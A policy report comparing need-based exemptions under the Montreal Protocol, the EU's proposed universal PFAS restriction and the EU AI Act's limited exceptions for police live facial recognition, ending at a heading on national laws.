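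In 2005, the United States set a date for ending sales of CFC salbutamol inhalers. Regulators took them off the market at the end of 2008, more than ten years after a substitute first went on sale. Patients paid more for a time, because cheap generic CFC inhalers disappeared while the replacements were still under patent. The replacements counted as economically feasible under the treaty, even though their price could be a hardship for uninsured patients. The patents also gave manufacturers a commercial reason to support the deadline once their own replacements were ready.

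Russia's request for 2014 shows how the procedure handled a late case. TEAP's medical committee first recommended 106 tonnes, half of what Russia wanted. UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2013) describes what followed. Russia warned of supply problems that would put patients at risk, and the UN agency helping to convert its factories provided a conversion schedule that ended in late 2014. Imported HFC inhalers were available, but the Russian authorities would not add more of them to the list of free medicines that many poorer patients relied on. The committee then recommended the full 212 tonnes, preferably from existing stockpiles, and the parties agreed in Decision XXV/2.

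The committee was right not to put patients' medicine at risk. But Russia's need for the second 106 tonnes had little to do with chemistry. A factory conversion was late and a reimbursement list was short, and the Russian government had some control over both. An expert panel can check whether a substitute works, but it is poorly placed to challenge a government's claim that its citizens will not be able to get the substitute.

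Because HFCs are greenhouse gases, inhaler makers are now changing propellants again. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the first inhaler with the propellant HFO-1234ze(E) has gone on sale in Britain, and that regulators in Australia, Europe and New Zealand have approved others. India, Russia, Turkey and Kenya asked the July 2026 meeting to put public health and affordability first.

### Laboratories and rocket motors

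The parties granted a worldwide exemption for laboratory work instead of reviewing requests country by country. Chemists use small amounts of very pure solvents as reagents and reference standards, and the emissions were too small to justify reviewing each laboratory. The parties later ended the exemption for individual procedures that had substitutes, including tests for oil in water and for tar in road surfaces. They have since made the exemption indefinite.

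Rocket makers had to apply for exemptions through the ordinary process. The United States obtained one for methyl chloroform, a solvent used in making the Space Shuttle's solid rocket motors. The need was real but narrow. A new solvent can weaken a bond inside a motor, so engineers have to requalify the whole process before anyone flies on it. In 2014, Russia requested 85 tonnes of the solvent CFC-113 for its aerospace industry. TEAP recommended that amount, and the parties approved it with no recorded argument. Such requests were the easiest to handle because they involved one industry, one solvent and a known quantity.

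### Methyl bromide and "critical" uses

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that growers inject into soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds. Others use it to fumigate stored food and buildings. In 1997, the parties set a separate test for exempting its uses in Decision IX/6, and called the uses that passed "critical" instead of "essential".

The critical-use exemption for methyl bromide has much the same condition about alternatives as the essential-use exemption, except that a substitute must suit the particular crop and circumstances. The necessity criterion differs in that a use is critical if the nominating country finds that losing methyl bromide for it would cause a significant market disruption. Growers therefore had to show that their market would suffer, but not that society needed their crop. Applicants must also show that somebody is working on alternatives.

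The US Environmental Protection Agency's *List of Critical Uses* mentions some sectors that once qualified but no longer do, including golf courses, turf, tobacco, ginger and pistachios. Golf courses would probably have failed the test applied to inhalers.

Industrialised countries had agreed to end most uses of methyl bromide by January 2005. For that year the United States requested an exemption for more than 10,000 tonnes and received one for about 9,500, roughly 37 percent of its 1991 consumption. The parties could not agree on the requests at their regular meeting in 2003, so they held an extraordinary meeting in 2004, the first in the treaty's history. The exempted amounts then fell every year. The American exemption was about 3,200 tonnes by 2010, and an annex published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, lists 231.54 tonnes for American strawberry fields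 in 2016.

Australia's exemption hardly changed. The country had banned methyl bromide from 2005 except for quarantine, pre-shipment treatment and chemical feedstock, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Methyl Bromide and the Montreal Protocol*, but some critical uses continued. The New Daily (2015) reported that nine growers in the Yarra Valley, near Melbourne, were still using nearly 30 tonnes a year. They grew 100 million strawberry runners a year, the young plants that fruit farms buy, and these supplied about 70 percent of the country's strawberries. The growers applied for an exemption every year, arguing that the alternatives would be financially crippling.

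Some of this was special pleading, but a nursery has a stronger case than a fruit farm, because a disease in its soil can spread to every farm it supplies. The parties kept accepting the argument, allowing Australia 29.76 tonnes for 2016 and, according to the Ozone Secretariat, 28.98 tonnes for 2023, a reduction of less than 3 percent in seven years.

Canada also had an exemption for strawberry runners. It received 5.261 tonnes for 2016 and 4.65 for 2023. The Ozone Secretariat gives 3.857 tonnes for 2024 and 2.85 for 2025, so Canada's allowance fell by almost half while Australia's stayed flat. The crop and the legal test were the same in both countries, which leaves local conditions and effort to explain the difference.

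Developing countries, which had until 2015 to phase out methyl bromide, resented rich countries' requests for exemptions. At the 2013 meeting, one delegate complained that many developing countries had worked hard to stop using it on soil, while parties with far more money and technology planned to keep asking for exemptions until 2016. The parties later tightened the research condition by requiring industrialised applicants to show that programmes to develop and deploy alternatives were in place.

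The critical-use category now seems almost empty. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026), the background note for the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, has no agenda item for critical uses. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at that meeting the parties cut the methyl bromide committee's regular reporting to once every two years.

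The concentration of methyl bromide in the air has been slower to fall, because the treaty's limits never covered quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which is fumigation to kill pests in traded goods such as timber and grain. Countries need no exemption for this use, and it takes thousands of tonnes a year. The methyl bromide committee told the July 2026 meeting that controls had phased out 62,000 tonnes worldwide, but that concentrations had stopped falling because quarantine and pre-shipment emissions continued "unabated", although effective and safer alternatives exist.

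The committee conceded that the choice of treatment depends on the pest and the cargo, and that pre-shipment treatment has more alternatives than quarantine. New Zealand and China have still cut their consumption sharply, while India and Pakistan have increased theirs considerably. New Zealand achieved its cut by regulating emissions, partly to protect workers' health and safety. Reductions were therefore possible, but no treaty procedure required India or Pakistan to explain why they were not making them.

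### Feedstocks

A feedstock is a chemical that a factory converts into another chemical. The gas HCFC-22, for instance, is a refrigerant, but manufacturers also convert it into the building blocks of fluorinated plastics. If the conversion is complete, no HCFC-22 reaches the air, and there is no obvious reason to restrict this use.

The drafters began with that reasoning. Ferris (2026), in *Ozone Governance and Feedstocks*, traces the rule back to the negotiations of 1987, when a working group noted that not all of the chemicals used as intermediates escaped to the atmosphere. The original treaty made no allowance for them. The parties interpreted feedstocks out of the production figures in 1989, and in 1990 they amended the treaty itself. Since then a country's production has been

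production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used entirely as feedstock.

In 1992 the parties agreed in Decision IV/12 that "insignificant" quantities left over from unreacted feedstock or emitted during manufacture would also not count as controlled substances. The decision gives no figure for "insignificant". If a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of a controlled gas, uses all of it as feedstock and leaks 3 percent, it releases 300 tonnes into the air, but its production under the treaty is zero.

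Feedstock users have never had to show that society needs their product, or that they could not make it some other way. The parties at first dealt with feedstocks together with process agents, which are chemicals that help a reaction along without becoming part of the product. TEAP then studied process agents separately, and from 1998 the parties introduced caps and emission controls for them. Countries still have to report feedstock use, but it has no cap.

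TEAP has found that emissions from feedstocks are higher than it once thought. *Repair delayed* (2026), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, describes new research suggesting that rising feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, towards the 2070s.

According to TEAP's chemicals committee, the growth in feedstock tonnage since 2020 is mostly HCFC-22 and similar gases, which do less damage to ozone per tonne than older substances, so tonnage alone overstates the problem. The committee attributes the recent growth in emissions mainly to demand for two ingredients of fluorinated plastics, one of which is used in non-stick coatings. Maine's staff advised against exempting the coating on frying pans, but the treaty does not require anyone to justify using an ozone-depleting gas to make it.

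Manufacturers still produce halon 1301 as a feedstock for the insecticide fipronil, and TEAP has calculated exceptionally high emission rates for this process. The insecticide maker doesn't need an essential-use exemption, although an airline that wanted newly made halon for its engines would.

In November 2025 several governments proposed a decision that would have invited countries to volunteer data on feedstock emissions but imposed no restrictions. Opponents disliked the extra work and pointed out that the treaty exempts feedstocks from its definition of production. They also doubted that feedstocks were causing the increase in emissions, and thought that some of the data belonged under the UN climate convention. Negotiators deleted the invitation to supply general emissions data but still could not agree on the rest, and the talks ended without a decision.

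Campaigners took up the larger question of the feedstock exemption in July 2026, around the working group's meeting in Bangkok. Ferris, a lawyer at the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, an advocacy group, argued that the treaty covers feedstocks but exempts them from its requirements. If so, the parties could narrow the exemption by an ordinary decision. One proposal was to cut feedstock use by 10 percent a year while keeping a time-limited exemption for essential uses. Feedstock users would then have to demonstrate need for the first time, nearly forty years after the treaty began.

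The proposal has made little progress. Feedstocks were not on the agenda for Kigali, and the secretariat's account of the results does not mention them. A serious objection to the proposal is that a 10 percent annual cut would apply equally to a tightly sealed plant and a leaky one. If leaks are the problem, emission limits like those already set for process agents would be more precise, but they would require the emissions data that the parties could not agree to request.

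### Why some exemptions shrank

The cases differ in the test that applied and in whether the parties fixed an amount that expired.

| Use | Test of need | Fixed amount and period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons for firefighting | Essential use | None granted for 1994 or 1995 | Users depend on old stocks |
| CFCs in inhalers | Essential use | Yes | Ended after 2015 |
| Laboratory chemicals | Essential use, granted worldwide | No | Continues indefinitely |
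| Methyl bromide for crops and buildings | Critical use | Yes | 2.85 tonnes for Canada in 2025 |
| Methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment | None | No | Continues |
| Feedstocks | None | No | Growing |

The wording of the necessity criterion seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The test for methyl bromide was loose enough for a golf course to pass, yet exemptions fell nearly to zero. Users had to apply every year for a specific amount and explain why it was not lower than the last one. The loose wording probably still delayed the phase-out by several years and allowed the use of many thousands of additional tonnes, since the American exemption began at more than a third of former use.

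Exemptions shrank fastest where users had a workable substitute and the parties had set a date after which they would consider no more requests. Australia's runner growers, who had no such substitute, went through annual review for well over a decade and barely reduced their exempted use. Without a deadline, CFC salbutamol inhalers stayed on sale in the United States for more than ten years alongside their replacement.

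The uses without a fixed amount have all persisted, but the open-ended treatment may not be the reason. The parties gave it to uses that they thought harmless, as with feedstocks, or too small to be worth the paperwork, as with laboratories, and some of these would have persisted under any rule. The open-ended treatment did, however, remove the occasion for checking. When the assumption about leaks turned out to be doubtful, critics had to reopen the matter, and a few objectors could stop them because the parties decide by consensus.

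The parties also had advantages that regulators of other technologies may lack. A few companies made CFCs, and the largest also sold the replacements. A few drug companies made most of the inhalers. A tonne of CFC does the same damage whoever releases it, so the parties could add up the exemptions and see whether the total was falling. Users can't reuse the gas once they have released it, so any further supply has to come from a factory that inspectors can find.

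Scientists can also check the reports against atmospheric measurements. But in 2025 those measurements implied emissions of one greenhouse gas, HFC-23, that differed by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes from what countries reported or experts estimated from industrial data, and the treaty's experts could not explain the gap. That is a large discrepancy for a regime with universal membership, and no comparable measurement exists for something people can copy, such as software or an AI model. A permit for 212 tonnes also runs out once the user has bought that amount, whereas a single permitted copy of a program may be all that anyone ever needs.

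## The European Union's attempt to restrict PFAS

Experts under the Montreal Protocol could review each request closely because they dealt with a few families of chemicals and largely the same industries every year. Since 2020 the European Union has been trying to judge thousands of uses of thousands of chemicals in a single proceeding. Halleux's *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, cites a study that found more than 200 categories of use for some 1,400 PFAS. The scientific evaluation ended on 19 November 2026, and there is still no general ban. Judging the uses of a general-purpose AI model would be more like judging the uses of PFAS than like judging requests for asthma inhalers.

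### Banning PFAS one at a time

Regulators started with PFOS and PFOA, the two PFAS that industry had produced in the largest amounts. PFOS was common in stain repellents and firefighting foam, and factories used PFOA to make fluoropolymers, the family of plastics that includes non-stick Teflon. International bans and restrictions now cover both, but manufacturers mostly switched to other PFAS. GenX replaced PFOA in fluoropolymer production, and PFBS replaced PFOS. Halleux notes that both replacements are now on the EU's candidate list of substances of very high concern, along with PFOA.

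GenX may not be as dangerous as PFOA, but it came into wide use as a replacement before regulators had decided whether it was acceptable. The alternatives criterion exists to prevent this mistake. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) finds that restricting one PFAS often leads companies to switch to another that is already on the market. A regulator that banned AI models by name would have similar trouble, because a developer could retrain a banned model slightly and release it under another name.

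Replacing CFCs to protect the ozone layer led to a slower case of regrettable substitution. Some of the fluorinated refrigerants and propellants that came after CFCs, and some pesticides, break down into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a very small PFAS. TFA dissolves easily in water, and waterworks can remove it only by reverse osmosis, which is expensive and wastes a good deal of the water. In June 2026 the risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction. The switch away from CFCs was still right, but the replacements were considered safer because of their effect on the ozone layer, and few people at the time were looking for TFA in groundwater.

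Regulating PFAS individually is also very slow. Klatt (2026), in *PFAS*, reports from the auditors' press conference that the EU takes six years on average to assess a hazard and another five to bring a restriction into force. At that rate, a regulator that handled 100 PFAS at a time would need 1,100 years to get through 10,000. In practice, regulators group closely related PFAS together. According to Générations Futures' *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants organiques* (2026), the EU has now added long-chain acids with 9 to 21 carbon atoms to its rules on persistent organic pollutants. This is faster, but it covers only one subgroup of a very large class of chemicals.

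Regulators also lack the data for case-by-case decisions. Researchers have health data on fewer than 50 PFAS, according to Halleux. The auditors concluded that REACH's principle of "no data, no market" has remained largely theoretical for PFAS. One reason, according to Klatt, is that companies have to supply full test data only for substances they make or import in quantities above 1,000 tonnes a year. Many PFAS stay below that threshold.

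### A ban on the whole group

In 2019 the EU's member governments asked the European Commission for a plan to eliminate all non-essential uses of PFAS, and the European Parliament pressed for firm deadlines the following year. In its October 2020 chemicals strategy, the Commission committed to restricting PFAS for all non-essential uses, including in consumer products. In July 2021 authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden registered their intention to propose the restriction, and they submitted the proposal to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in January 2023.

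The proposal identifies PFAS by their structure, building on a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which covers any substance with at least one carbon atom that carries two or three fluorine atoms and no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. The number of such substances is uncertain. Halleux puts it at more than 10,000, while the law firm CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* puts it at around 14,000. The exact count matters less under a structural definition, because the ban would also apply to PFAS invented later.

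The ban would apply to the manufacture, sale and use of PFAS, on their own or in products, above set concentrations. It would cover every use without a derogation, including uses the five countries did not know about. Most derogations would last 5 or 12 years, depending on how soon a substitute is likely to be available, and would begin after a general 18-month transition period.

| State of the alternatives | Derogation | Time until the ban applies |
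|---|---|---|
| Available | None | 18 months |
| In development, but not ready when the restriction takes effect | 5 years | 6.5 years |
| Research has found none, or certification would take more than five years | 12 years | 13.5 years |

The proposal excludes active ingredients in pesticides, biocides and medicines because other laws already regulate them, and it makes special allowances for spare parts, second-hand goods and recycled materials. Factories could keep making PFAS for the permitted uses if they stayed within emission limits.

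Even the longest standard derogation, 12 years, may be too short for some industries. With the transition period, it would give aircraft makers 13 and a half years to use the halon substitute 2-BTP, but they may want assurance of as many as 25 before they commit to it.

### Substitutes without necessity

The Commission promised to end non-essential uses, but the proposal has no essential-use test. To restrict a substance under REACH, the EU must find an unacceptable risk that requires EU-wide action, and it must consider the social and economic effects, including the availability of alternatives. It does not have to decide separately whether society needs the use.

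The Commission had intended to change this. Its 2020 strategy also announced a revision of REACH, the obvious place to add the essential-use concept. The Commission has since abandoned the revision, so its 2024 criteria for essential uses have no legal force in the PFAS case. The five countries had to work with the existing law.

The proposed restriction roughly applies the alternatives criterion on its own. Suppose that a dialysis machine and an expensive espresso machine each contain a PFAS seal with no known substitute. Both seals would qualify for a 12-year exemption under the criteria in the table. The espresso machine would immediately fail the Montreal test, as the coffee maker did in Maine.

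A cost assessment can partly separate the two cases, since losing dialysis would do far more harm than losing espresso. But banning a luxury that employs many people and earns large profits can appear to cost more than banning a device that keeps a few hundred patients alive. Economists can correct for this by putting a high value on health, but they are then judging necessity within the cost calculation, where the public is less likely to notice.

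Because the length of a derogation depends on the state of research, a company close to finding a substitute has little reason to announce it before the derogations are settled. An industry with a partly working substitute gets 5 years, and one that has found nothing gets 12. The five countries did look for evidence of research before proposing the longer period, which gives some protection against companies that have not tried. A study for the Belgian chemical industry federation found that Europe needs far more patents on PFAS substitutes and that China already has the most, so European companies may end up buying substitutes from a competitor.

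Unlike the Montreal exemptions, the derogations set no limit on quantity. Even the exemptions for methyl bromide, which had to pass only a looser test, specified a tonnage for each country and year. A European derogation would let every company in a sector use as much PFAS as it liked until the derogation expired. Companies would have to report their uses and quantities under derogations of 12 years or more, and for all fluorinated gases, so the Commission should at least be able to see whether use is falling.

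The closest equivalent to an annual application is a site management plan. Any company using a derogation for fluoropolymers, or for a related group of fluorinated oils and greases, would have to write down which substances it uses, for which products, and why. It would have to review the plan every year and keep it at the factory. Regulators would see the plan only if an inspector asked for it, whereas TEAP's committees read every justification they received.

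### The two committees

ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) examines hazards, emissions and risks. Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* explains that ECHA's Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis (SEAC) examines alternatives, costs and transition periods, and judges whether the restriction is proportionate. Under REACH, RAC has nine months to form an opinion and SEAC has twelve. From the start of the public consultation in March 2023, RAC took almost three years and SEAC about three years and eight months.

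The volume of evidence accounts for much of the delay. The first consultation ran for six months in 2023 and drew more than 5,600 comments. A second, on SEAC's draft opinion, ran from 26 March to 25 May 2026 and drew over 3,500 more. SEAC adopted its final opinion 178 days later, which meant handling an average of about 20 comments a day. The breadth of the ban made a large response almost certain, because a company with a use that the proposal didn't mention would lose that use unless it wrote in. Companies also usually know more than officials about whether a substitute works in their own products.

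To keep the work manageable, the committees went through the uses by sector. The timetable in *Next steps ECHA assessment PFAS universal restriction under REACH* (Enes and Mezzasalma) shows them reaching textiles and food packaging in November 2024, fluorinated gases in March 2025 and medical devices in June 2025. Electronics and semiconductors took until December 2025.

The 2023 comments pointed out uses that the original proposal had treated thinly or missed, and the five countries assessed eight more sectors, for a total of 23. ECHA (2026) lists the eight as printing, seals, machinery, other medical applications, military uses, explosives, technical textiles and broader industrial uses. The committees considered the countries' assessments of these sectors but did not evaluate the sectors in detail themselves.

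Leaving eight sectors unstudied is a serious gap, because the ban would still apply to them. An overly generous derogation could go unnoticed, since no committee has checked the claim that substitutes are missing. If a derogation is too narrow or absent, a factory could lose a part that it cannot replace, and seals and machinery are used in nearly every other sector, including those that the committees did study. ECHA's choice is understandable, because the alternative was probably to delay the opinions again, but about a third of the sectors have been carefully assessed only once, by the authorities proposing the ban.

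RAC adopted its opinion in early March 2026, concluding that PFAS pose serious and growing risks that existing rules do not control. According to CDX's *EU PFAS Restriction* (2026), RAC treats PFAS as substances without a threshold, meaning it regards any release as potentially harmful. This removes the dose-response argument that normally takes up much of a risk assessment. It also leaves RAC with no principled way to call a small release acceptable, so SEAC has to justify any exceptions.

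SEAC agreed its draft a week later. Both committees thought an EU-wide restriction was the best response, and by Halleux's account both found the proposed ban with derogations practical and proportionate. However, EcoMundo's *PFAS restriction under REACH* (2026), a consultancy's summary, describes them as diverging on proportionality. Their different tasks explain much of this divergence. SEAC had to assess what companies and patients would lose, and it supported targeted derogations, while RAC concentrated on limiting the damage from any derogations politicians might grant.

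RAC wanted a management plan for every site that continued to use PFAS under a derogation, whereas the five countries had asked for plans only for sites using certain groups of PFAS. It also wanted companies to monitor their emissions, report them to ECHA and label their products. SEAC, whose main job is to judge proportionality, supported these measures but could not say whether they were proportionate. This leaves the Commission to guess at their cost.

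The committees also differed over excluding pesticides, biocides and medicines from the restriction. RAC found that the laws on these products do not fully deal with persistent emissions and recommended adding controls to those laws. SEAC objected to the exclusion itself, saying that the five countries had not justified what amounts to a derogation without a time limit. The economists on SEAC were probably right to take the stricter position, since pesticides are one of the main sources of TFA and farmers spread them directly on the soil. Feedstocks similarly escaped scrutiny under the Montreal Protocol.

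SEAC adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* puts the formal evaluation at almost five and a half years, starting from the registration in July 2021, and notes that the five countries had already been collecting evidence for more than a year. Also on 19 November, ECHA announced that it favoured a far-reaching restriction, according to *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026), a dpa-AFX news report. The committees supported a restriction with justified exceptions, according to ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026), so the final opinions kept the basic design of 2023.

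### Fluoropolymers and the dispute over a group ban

Scientists who favour a group ban start with the fact that every PFAS in the proposal either persists or breaks down into another PFAS that does. Cleaning up PFAS once they have spread is nearly impossible. Halleux cites an estimate that removing and destroying the PFAS released in a single year would probably cost more than the world's annual economic output.

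Environmental groups want few derogations, all with strict time limits, and want regulators to resolve any remaining uncertainty in favour of caution, according to *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026) from EEB, a network of European campaign groups. Past decisions support this position. Halleux reports a study for the Commission that put the health costs of just four PFAS, all already regulated in the EU, at €39.5 billion a year. *Forever chemicals to cost Europe half a trillion euros by 2050* (Weizman, 2026) gives the Commission's estimate of total pollution and health costs by mid-century as at least €440 billion.

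This case is weakest on toxicity. Health data exist for fewer than 50 of the 10,000 substances, so nobody can show that all of them are harmful, and Halleux acknowledges that properties such as toxicity and mobility vary across the group. Supporters of the ban reply that waiting for such data allowed GenX to come into use. That reply is fair, but it relies on persistence alone to justify a ban, which many people in industry do not accept.

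Manufacturers want regulators to assess the risks of different PFAS separately, and they argue for this most strongly in the case of fluoropolymers. These are solid, stable plastics whose molecules, according to their makers, are too large to enter living cells. Fluoropolymers are also hard to replace in cables, membranes, chip factories and medical devices. Opponents of a broad ban warn of disrupted supply chains, medicine shortages and damage to the clean technologies that Europe needs to cut carbon emissions.

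Germany has moved towards this position, although its own authorities helped to write the proposal. On 26 March 2026, the day ECHA published the committees' opinions, the German government issued a chemicals strategy calling for a risk-based and differentiated approach. LexBlog reports that the strategy supports unlimited derogations where no alternative is foreseeable and names fluoropolymers as a case for separate treatment. In LexBlog's reading, Germany appears to reject a group ban.

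The argument for exempting fluoropolymers is persuasive for a gasket that sits inside a pump for twenty years, but much less so for the factory that made it. PFOA and GenX both became pollutants largely because fluoropolymer plants used them as processing aids, and some of Europe's most contaminated places are close to such plants. The plastic also has to be disposed of when the pump is scrapped. Stricter conditions on production and disposal would address these problems directly. They would justify treating fluoropolymers differently from sprays and waxes, but not leaving fluoropolymers out of the restriction.

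Unlimited derogations are harder to defend. Germany reasonably argues that a 12-year deadline may not be credible if nobody can foresee a substitute, and that companies planning a factory will notice. But the slow phase-out of CFC inhalers in the United States illustrates the risk of having no date at all. A derogation with no end date but a compulsory review every few years would give industry some of the certainty it wants and still require checks for substitutes.

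### From "non-essential uses" to "critical applications"

The Commission has changed how it describes its goal. In its July 2025 action plan for the chemicals industry, it said it would consider a ban on PFAS in consumer uses such as cosmetics, food contact materials and outdoor clothing. Where there are no adequate alternatives, it might allow industrial uses to continue for "critical applications, such as health, defence, semiconductors, and other strategic sectors". Companies would have to reduce emissions, and these uses could continue only until acceptable substitutes appeared. Halleux calls this a shift from the promise to restrict all non-essential uses.

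The new wording is looser in several ways. "Strategic" refers to economic and military competition, and a sector can be strategic even if some of its uses are unnecessary. Officials who examine each use can easily tell the surgical lamp from the shop lamp, but a permission for the whole lighting industry would cover both. The action plan also refers to alternatives that perform adequately, whereas the 2024 criteria accepted some loss of performance if society could tolerate it. The phrase "until acceptable substitutes are found" also sets no end date.

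The change may make little difference for consumer products, since most of them would fail an essential-use test anyway. The environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, said in January 2026 that clarity on PFAS, with bans for consumer uses, was "a top priority for both citizens and businesses". The Commission's list for a possible ban includes waterproof jackets, which Cousins and colleagues could not confidently classify.

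The division between consumer and critical uses is hardest to apply to uses that are neither. A seal in a biscuit factory is an industrial use, so the consumer ban would not cover it, but biscuit-making is not a strategic sector either. Printing, machinery and technical textiles contain many uses like this, and they are among the sectors that the committees did not evaluate in detail. An essential-use test would at least give officials a criterion for judging such uses. Without one, they will have to rely on the derogation periods or on whichever industry argues best.

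The European Parliament has called for a phase-out of PFAS that starts with consumer goods, but it has also insisted on preserving "essential uses" in medical devices, pharmaceuticals and products for the climate and digital transitions. Politicians therefore continue to use the term "essential" when debating the restriction, although EU chemicals law still doesn't define it.

The decision now passes to the Commission, which will draft the restriction and put it to a committee of officials from the member states. Approval requires 55 percent of the countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany, with nearly a fifth of the population, could supply more than half of the 35 percent needed to block the draft, but at least three other countries would have to join it. Norway helped write the proposal but has no vote because it is not an EU member. If the draft passes,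 Parliament and the member governments usually have three months to object.

### The auditors' report

The European Court of Auditors published its report on 18 November 2026, one day before SEAC finished. It examined 2020 to early 2026 and concluded that the EU's procedures for regulating chemicals are complex, lengthy and poorly suited to PFAS. Joëlle Elvinger, the member responsible for the audit, said in essence that the measures are too slow, and described PFAS to reporters as a ticking time bomb.

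The most awkward finding for supporters of a group ban is that no one has started another procedure to restrict PFAS at EU level since the five countries made their proposal. Elvinger told reporters that the pending proposal was blocking other plans, and that it was still unclear whether the restriction would come at all. A narrower proposal, for example on cosmetics and clothing, might have been law by now.

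The size of the PFAS proposal cannot be the only cause of delay, though officials would understandably hesitate to prepare a small restriction while a large one was under way. EEB's *Europe's bold chemical safety drive is on ice* describes a review by the EEB, a campaign group, and the lawyers' organisation ClientEarth of the restrictions that the Commission planned in 2022. They found nearly two thirds of the 22 files effectively frozen. The plan also covered flame retardants, bisphenols and PVC, which are much smaller groups than PFAS. The EEB has an interest in making the Commission look slow, but a count of stalled files is fairly easy to check.

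Lawmakers have restricted PFAS through other laws. EU packaging rules have limited PFAS in food packaging since August 2026, and a ban on their intentional use in toys begins in August 2030. France banned PFAS in cosmetics, clothing, shoes and ski wax from January 2026. In July 2026, Denmark banned the sale to consumers of clothes and shoes containing PFAS above a threshold. Cousins and colleagues had classed most of these products as non-essential or borderline in 2019. Governments could ban these uses without a general theory of which uses are necessary, because substitutes were already on sale.

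This product-by-product approach does not address the sources of PFAS pollution. A French ban on fluorinated ski wax does not stop a chemical plant from discharging PFAS into a river, and companies in other countries can still sell the wax. The approach also divides the single market, which is one reason even some manufacturers would like a common European rule.

Enforcement is weak too. A third of the 27 member states told the auditors that they had carried out no targeted checks on PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025. This matters because, once the scheme grants a derogation, its main safeguard is a plan that companies keep on their own premises.

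The auditors recommended that the Commission speed up the decision on the PFAS proposal by 2027, without prejudging the result, and streamline its procedures for harmful PFAS by 2029. They found the process slow, but they did not examine the economic effects of restrictions, so they could not judge how much of the time was justified. Some of it surely was, because the committees learned about whole sectors from the comments, and the ban as first proposed would have covered uses that none of the five authorities had assessed.

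Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the legislation is due in early 2027, and the law firm White & Case, in *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward*, expects it to be adopted that year. If the restriction took effect at the start of 2028, the general ban would apply from the middle of 2029. The five-year derogations would end in mid-2034 and the 12-year ones in mid-2041, nearly 21 years after the Commission made its promise.

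## Need tests already in law for AI and for dangerous biology

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains something close to an essential-use test, which the EU has not managed to put into its chemicals law. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except where strictly necessary for a few listed purposes. UNESCO and the French standards body have also written need tests for AI, though neither is binding. The United States spent several years applying a need test to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Legislators and officials can evidently write such a test for a technology, but it is much harder to find anyone whom one has stopped.

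### Live facial recognition by police

A live facial recognition system compares the faces passing a camera with a database of people the police are looking for. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists four conditions that must all be met for the Act's ban on these systems to apply. The system must identify people at a distance without their involvement, in real time, in a place open to the public, and for law enforcement. The ban does not cover unlocking a phone with one's face, because the phone only checks whether the user is its owner. The European Commission's guidelines give two main reasons for the ban. Feeling constantly watched may keep people away from demonstrations, and technical errors may affect some groups more than others.

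The Act allows exceptions for three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The legislators settled the necessity criterion themselves by writing this list. A recital to the Act, reproduced by Springlex, limits the exceptions to situations where use is "strictly necessary to achieve a substantial public interest" that outweighs the risks. Police cannot add to the list by arguing that another purpose matters just as much. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, they may not use the technology to find a shoplifter.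 The Commission's criteria for essential uses of chemicals are looser in this respect, because their list of purposes critical to society is open-ended.

The test applied to each case is mostly about means. A judge or an independent authority must approve every use in advance, and may do so only if "objective evidence or clear indications" (*Article 5 prohibited AI practices*, a copy of the Act's text) show that the use is necessary and proportionate for one of the three purposes. Police must also consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be if they did not use the system, which is very close to the philosopher's strict sense of need. The Act has no separate alternatives criterion, but a court that takes "strictly necessary" seriously would still ask whether officers could achieve the same purpose another way, such as finding a missing teenager by phoning her friends.

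The exceptions do not apply automatically. A member state must first pass a national law, and it may adopt only some of the three. The police force must then assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database before requesting permission for a particular use. In an emergency officers may start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete everything if the authority refuses. Even with permission, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

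Legal scholars writing on Verfassungsblog find the exceptions to these rules vague and the safeguards insufficient. Their criticism is fair for the terrorism exception, since police in any large capital could say in most weeks that an attack was foreseeable, but it is less convincing for the search for a named victim.

A more basic weakness is that the ban is narrow. It covers only the use of the technology, so companies may still build and sell it. Police who run the same software on recordings some hours later fall under the Act's lighter rules for high-risk systems, although FPF notes that a trivial delay would not exempt them from the ban. The ban also leaves out private businesses that look for crime on their own behalf. A supermarket might therefore be able to scan for shoplifters live when the police cannot, but only if it satisfied the high-risk rules and the EU's data protection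 law, which is far from certain.

Most of the rest of the AI Act has no need test. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* compares the Act's treatment of high-risk systems, such as software that sifts job applications, to the safety-engineering principle that a risk is tolerable once it is as low as reasonably practicable. The software's maker has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but nobody has to show that employers need the software.

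### The first national laws

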